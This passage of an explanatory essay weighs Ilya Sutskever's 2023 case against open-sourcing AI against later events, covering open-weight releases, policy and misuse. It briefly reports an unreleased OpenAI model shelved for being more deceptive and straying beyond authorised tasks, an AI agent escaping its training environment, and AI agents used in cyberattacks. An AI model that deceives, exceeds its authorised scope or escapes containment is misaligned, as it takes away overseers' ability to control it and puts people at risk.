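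Sutskever disagrees with them about step 6. He expected models to become so capable that people could easily use them to cause great harm, while the finding of low risk assumes that this won't happen. A result about the models of early 2024 can't refute a prediction about much stronger ones, and the prediction doesn't show that the result was wrong when it was published.

One of the assumptions has since become easier to check. In cyber evaluations that the UK's AI Security Institute reported in July 2026, leading open-weight models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier, according to *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026). The lag had been six to ten months in 2025. Defenders who use the best closed models therefore still have a head start, but it is shrinking. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* also cautions that the gap between release dates is different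 from the time an attacker would need to find a substitute.

Kapoor and colleagues admit that their framework can't settle whether to release a model, because it doesn't weigh benefits against risks and can't cover dangers nobody has thought of. They also set aside scenarios in which AI itself takes over, so the framework doesn't address the fear in Sutskever's 2016 email. The remaining disagreement between the two papers is largely about who has to prove what. Seger and colleagues want caution before the evidence is complete, since a mistaken release can't be undone, while Kapoor and colleagues want evidence that releasing a model adds danger, because keeping it closed has drawbacks too.

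### Why weights and training data need separate arguments

A model's weights usually fit in a file smaller than 256 gigabytes, according to Seger and colleagues. A developer can stop offering the download, but it can't delete the copies people have already made or stop them from sharing those copies. Later safety updates don't solve the problem, since anyone who wants the abilities an update removes will keep the old version. Tse and colleagues call release "one-directional", because a developer can open a closed model at any time but can't close an open one. This is a strong reason to wait when in doubt, but it doesn't establish how long to wait, and waiting delays the benefits for everyone who would have put the model to good use.

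A published description of a training set can't be taken back either, but its consequences are much smaller. Seger and colleagues explain in their guide to a model's components that training data helps people understand a model. But nobody can run a model from the data alone, and to build one they would also need the architecture, the training code and a great deal of computing power. Schmidt was asking for even less than the data itself, since he could have learned much of what he wanted to know from a summary of the sources and filters.

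Disclosing some of the training data might be risky. A model that has learned from virology papers might be better at helping with dangerous biology, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence. A precise list of such papers could therefore conceivably help the wrong person. But OpenAI could have left out that list and described the rest of the data. If it had removed such papers, it could have said so, which the public would want to know. OpenAI therefore needed the competition argument to justify complete silence about GPT-4's data, because the case against releasing the model's weights did not justify it.

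### How researchers put the question in 2026

Recent reviews have kept ideas from each paper. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats marginal risk as one way to assess a release, but warns that small increases can add up. If each new open model makes some attack 5% more likely to succeed than the one before, no single release looks alarming, but after ten releases the attack is about 63% more likely to succeed. Developers who compare each model only with the last one will miss the cumulative increase.

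The other change is in how developers should test their models. Because anyone can alter an open-weight model, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for testing the harm it could do after malicious fine-tuning, which is close to what Seger and colleagues had recommended. Tse and colleagues want the warning levels for dangerous capabilities set lower for open-weight models than for closed ones. One of the two organisations behind their framework, the Chinese company Z.AI, releases open models itself. Tse and colleagues leave out one of Sutskever's worries, that humans could lose control of AI, because they see no substantial evidence that open weights make this danger worse.

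Whether openness favours defenders is still in dispute. Forward Future's *The Refusal Nobody Tests For* quotes a reply from the AI company Anthropic's side to an open letter supporting open weights. The reply calls open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good", but says that broad access to stronger capabilities is at least as likely to favour attackers as defenders. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) is more cautious. Citing Kapoor and colleagues, it says it is still unclear how much risk open-weight models add compared with closed ones.

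## Has his forecast about open-source AI come true?

In March 2023 Sutskever expected everyone to see within "a few years" that open-sourcing AI was unwise. Three years and nine months later, that hasn't happened. He has been more accurate in predicting that people would be able to do great harm with AI models quite easily, and that safety would overtake competition as the reason for withholding information about them.

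### Did everyone come to agree?

The weights of Meta's LLaMA language models were already circulating online when Sutskever spoke. Meta had announced the models, which have 7 to 65 billion parameters, on 24 February 2023 and offered the weights to researchers who applied for them. About a week later someone posted a download link on the message board 4chan. On 13 March, the day before OpenAI announced GPT-4, a group at Stanford reported that it had fine-tuned the smallest LLaMA model to follow instructions for less than $600.

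Two US senators complained to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, about the leak. Meta still let anyone download its next model, Llama 2, in July 2023, and a year later did the same with the 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. Zuckerberg argued then that closing models would not keep them from hostile states, which could steal them.

Meta has since become more selective. In July 2025 Zuckerberg wrote that the company would have to be careful about what it open-sourced. In April 2026 it did not release the weights of Muse Spark, the first of a new series of models, but said it hoped to open-source later versions.

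On 24 July 2026, Meta, Microsoft, IBM and 22 other organisations signed Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter urging policymakers not to restrict open models too early. The signatories concede that developers lose control of weights once they release them, but argue that attackers will use advanced AI anyway, so defenders need comparably capable models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did not sign. Nvidia has a commercial interest in open models because companies that run them on their own machines mostly buy its chips. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said earlier that year that open models produced a quarter of tokens (the fragments of text that models generate), according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open weights letter* (2026).

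### OpenAI's own change of mind

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released the weights of R1, a model that works through problems step by step before answering. In mathematics and coding, it performed about as well as OpenAI's best publicly available model. On 31 January a Reddit user asked Altman whether he would consider publishing OpenAI's research. He was in favour, and said "we have been on the wrong side of history here" (Fortune, *Sam Altman says OpenAI is ‘on the wrong side of history’*, 2025). He said OpenAI needed a different open-source strategy, but that not everyone at the company agreed and that it wasn't the highest priority.

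Less than two years after OpenAI's chief scientist said the company had been wrong to be open, Altman, its chief executive, said it had been wrong to be closed. Sutskever had left the company by then. Altman's answer, like Sutskever's, moved from publishing research to open-sourcing. The Decoder's *OpenAI's Altman signals shift in open-source strategy and dwindling lead* points out that Altman had earlier given safety as the main reason for keeping models closed. DeepSeek's success had increased the competition but had not made open models safer.

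In August 2025 OpenAI released the two gpt-oss models, its first language models since GPT-2 whose weights anyone could download. Altman had postponed the release for more safety tests, noting that OpenAI could not take the weights back.

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI tested the larger of the two models. To imitate a capable adversary, the company trained the model to stop refusing harmful requests, then trained it further to be as good as it could make it at biology and hacking. The resulting model did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "High" level of danger in both fields. It did slightly better than existing open models on some biology tests but was not a large advance over them.

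This combines the test after malicious fine-tuning that Seger and colleagues had recommended with the comparison that Kapoor and colleagues wanted. It gives good reason to think that gpt-oss added little danger when OpenAI released it. But the result was reassuring partly because of what competitors had already released, so the same model would have looked riskier a year earlier. The result is also no guide to whether OpenAI should release a stronger model.

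OpenAI has not gone back to promising open models in general. Altman (2026) wrote in *Our principles* on 26 April that OpenAI wants to put "truly general AI in the hands of as many people as possible". He promised people access to AI and broad freedom in using OpenAI's services, but did not mention giving them model weights. The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles* observes that this lets OpenAI talk about decentralising power while remaining the central provider.

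Altman did mention weights once, when he called OpenAI's past nervousness about releasing the GPT-2 weights "a misplaced worry". But he credited that worry with leading OpenAI to iterative deployment, its practice of releasing successive systems so that society can adjust to each. His view of GPT-2 is hard to reconcile with Sutskever's "We were wrong", because it implies that OpenAI's mistake in 2019 was being too cautious.

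### US policy

In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the US Commerce Department, reported that the evidence did not justify restricting open weights. It advised the government to keep collecting evidence and be ready to act. The Trump administration went further in its AI Action Plan of July 2025. The plan supports the use of open-source AI, according to the summary in *2025 AI Action Plan*, an entry in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents.

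Since then the argument in Washington has mostly been about China. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order calling for a framework to test advanced models before release. *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that the voluntary reviews officials previewed in August exempted open-weight models, though officials were considering whether to include them. The exemption is strange from a safety point of view, because a review before release matters most for a model that nobody can withdraw afterwards. By September Congress was advancing a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

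On 20 November 2026 Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, the Republican chairs of two House committees, published the results of a seven-month investigation (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). They found that American companies were adopting Chinese open-weight models because the models were cheap, adaptable and nearly as good as the leading American ones. They warned that China wanted to create lasting dependence, and that a downloaded model is harder to trace and replace than Huawei's telephone equipment had been. Smalley (2026) reports in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that their 12 recommendations include keeping Chinese models out of federal contract work and starting an American open-weight initiative.

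The two chairs agree with Sutskever about part of the danger. They write that Chinese developers are making powerful hacking abilities freely available, and that anyone can strip a model's safeguards for a few thousand dollars of computing. But an American model's safeguards could be stripped just as cheaply, so releasing more American open models would reduce dependence on China without making safeguards any harder to remove.

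Sutskever's forecast, as he worded it, has failed if even people who consider open weights a security risk want more of them. His later, qualified view, that releasing models becomes irresponsible above some level of capability, has held up better. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all withhold the weights of their strongest models, but they also have commercial reasons to do so, which makes this weak evidence of what they believe about safety.

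### Have open weights caused the harm he expected?

The clearest case so far came from South Korea, where banks began to discover breaches at the end of September 2026 that the authorities think AI agents carried out. Smalley (2026), in *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks*, reports that the attacks exposed the names, incomes, borrowing histories and other personal data of at least 68,000 people at seven or more financial institutions. President Lee Jae Myung said that people could now hack with AI "with ease even without specialized skills", which is close to what Sutskever had predicted.

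The security company CrowdStrike found that the attacker had used ARTEX, a Chinese tool that probes computer systems for weaknesses by itself, along with open-weight models from DeepSeek and another Chinese company, Zhipu. Lee (2026), in *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks*, adds that the attacker also used Grok 4.6, a model from Musk's company xAI, and Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code. This makes it hard to say how much the open weights contributed. Perhaps the attacker could have managed without them. (CrowdStrike, incidentally, had signed the July letter in favour of open weights.)

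Criminals and spies also misuse closed models. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code to attack about thirty organisations, and that the AI had carried out most of the operation. Anthropic noticed, banned the accounts and warned the victims, which no company could have done with an open model. But the group had got into some of its targets before Anthropic stopped it, so monitoring gives only limited protection.

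Open models have done their most obvious damage by generating sexual imagery, which did not require them to be especially capable. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes images of child abuse, counted 3,440 AI-generated abuse videos in 2025, up from 13 in 2024. Offenders favour open models because they can run and adapt them in private. Companies that host their own models can prevent this kind of abuse, but they don't always choose to. Around New Year 2026, users of Grok, which xAI runs on its own servers, produced enormous numbers of sexualised pictures of real people.

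None of this is a catastrophe on the scale Sutskever had in mind when he talked about AGI, and there is no public record of an open model being involved in one. That could change as the models improve. The gap between open and closed models is already small. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in October 2025 that the best open models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average. In the UK's 2026 cyber tests, the lag was four to seven months.

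The House chairs cite a case that fits this range. In September 2026, an American developer reported that Zhipu's newest open model could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had judged too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The developer competes with Zhipu, but the US standards agency NIST also called Zhipu's model the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks so far.

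If that comparison is right, keeping Mythos Preview closed gave defenders about five months to prepare before anyone could download a similar model. Whether that was enough depends on how quickly they fixed their systems. The comparison would also mean that one company withholding its weights now delays the open release of similar models by months, and that a rule against open-sourcing would have to cover Chinese developers to delay it much longer.

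### Did safety become the main reason for withholding?

In the autumn of 2026 companies withheld several things for reasons that look much more like safety than the reasons OpenAI gave for GPT-4.

Anthropic released one model under two names on 9 November. Anyone can use Claude Fable 5.2, which has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Cybersecurity and biomedical research organisations can apply for Claude Mythos 5.2, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Anthropic gives up some customers by restricting Mythos, so competition does not explain the restriction. Competition might still explain why Anthropic keeps the weights of both versions private.

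OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026) quotes the company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, as saying that the model fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The problem was the model's own behaviour. The Wall Street Journal had reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks people authorised.

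That September OpenAI also paused the training and testing of its most capable models, after an AI agent escaped from its closed training environment. Altman and Brockman later wrote that the pause came "at a real competitive cost" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). Safety and competition had both been reasons for secrecy about GPT-4 in 2023, but in these later cases they conflicted, and OpenAI accepted a commercial loss.

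The third case concerns research. In a joint statement of 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI said that, while testing unreleased models, each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They told the US government first and are withholding their methods and the names of the algorithms. Two days earlier, Mowshowitz (2026) had reported in *AI #197* that eight technology companies and the government were urging everyone to move quickly to newer cryptography. He commented that such discoveries could have terrifying consequences if closed American models did not have a large lead.

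This is close to what Sutskever predicted to Kahn, that safety would one day require limits on what companies disclose. But the companies are withholding what their models discovered, whereas he was talking about how developers make the models. The reason for secrecy here should also weaken as people switch to the newer US standards, which are not affected. Training methods have no similar point after which they would become safe to publish.

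Sutskever was largely right that safety would become a main reason for holding back models. But competition still seems to be the main reason companies don't disclose how they build them.

### What happened to research disclosure?

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, led by researchers at Stanford, scores AI companies out of 100 for how much they disclose about their models, including data, computing power, risks and use.

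| Edition | Companies | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 |
| December 2025 | 13 | 40 |

The researchers changed the companies and the questions between editions, and made the questions harder in 2025, so the fall from 58 to 40 overstates the decline. In 2025, IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney scored 14. Meta scored 31, although it had let people download its models for years. Companies disclosed least about their training data and computing power, which OpenAI had also withheld about GPT-4.

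The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had also added layers of approval for papers and a six-month embargo on "strategic" ones about generative AI. Current and former researchers said the aim was to protect Google's lead. The change fits what Sutskever called the "maturation of the field" and had little to do with safety.

Lawmakers, meanwhile, have begun to require more disclosure. Since August 2025 the EU's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data and to keep technical documentation that regulators can demand. Models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. Free and open-source models below the law's highest risk category are exempt from the documentation requirement but still need the summary. In California, two laws took effect in January 2026. One requires developers of generative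 AI to outline their training data, and the other requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report on new models. These laws give people some of what Schmidt asked for in 2023, but none requires a company to tell the public how many parameters a model has.

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI unexpectedly published its internal scores for how well its models predict text, in Pachocki (2026), *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Jakub Pachocki has Sutskever's old job as chief scientist. The measure is log-perplexity, the average of −log *p* over the pieces of a text the model has not trained on, where *p* is the probability the model gave each piece before seeing it. Lower scores are better, and a model that gave every piece a probability of 1 would score 0. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91 and an unnamed model about 0.76, according to Aubard (2026), in *OpenAI dévoile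 ses chiffres internes*.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the score barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. He infers that nearly all of OpenAI's improvement in that period came from later stages of training, after a model has learned to predict text. The score does not reflect those stages. It also depends on the test text and on how a model divides text into pieces, which makes it hard to compare companies' models.

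Pachocki wrote that publishing the scores "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand", but that the urgency of shared safety measures outweighed this. The only drawback he weighed was commercial. OpenAI hopes that companies can use such scores to agree on limits. Sutskever had expected safety to become a reason for disclosing less, but Pachocki, his successor, gave it as a reason to publish the scores. The disclosure is small, though, and doesn't include what data OpenAI used or how it trained the models.

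### Sutskever's own course

Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024 and founded Safe Superintelligence a month later. By August 2026 the company had published no research, and its website had long offered little more than a mission statement and a jobs page, according to *Ilya新模型要来了* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. The company had raised $7 billion without selling a product. The investor Gavin Baker said its first model would appear within days, according to Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026), but no launch seems to have followed.

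The company originally meant to work in private until it had built superintelligence. Sutskever told Patel in November 2025 that he now put more weight on releasing AI gradually. He said people find it hard to imagine very powerful AI from essays, so developers have to show it to them. He expected AI companies to become much more cautious about safety once their systems felt powerful, and he expected governments and the public to want to act. In the interview, he also declined to explain one of his technical ideas, because researchers no longer discuss all such ideas freely.

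Sutskever does not appear to have spoken publicly about open source since 2023. His support for gradual release doesn't commit him to open source, because people can see what a model does by using it through an API. But it does make public access part of his case for safety, a connection he had hardly mentioned when he told Vincent that OpenAI had been wrong about openness.
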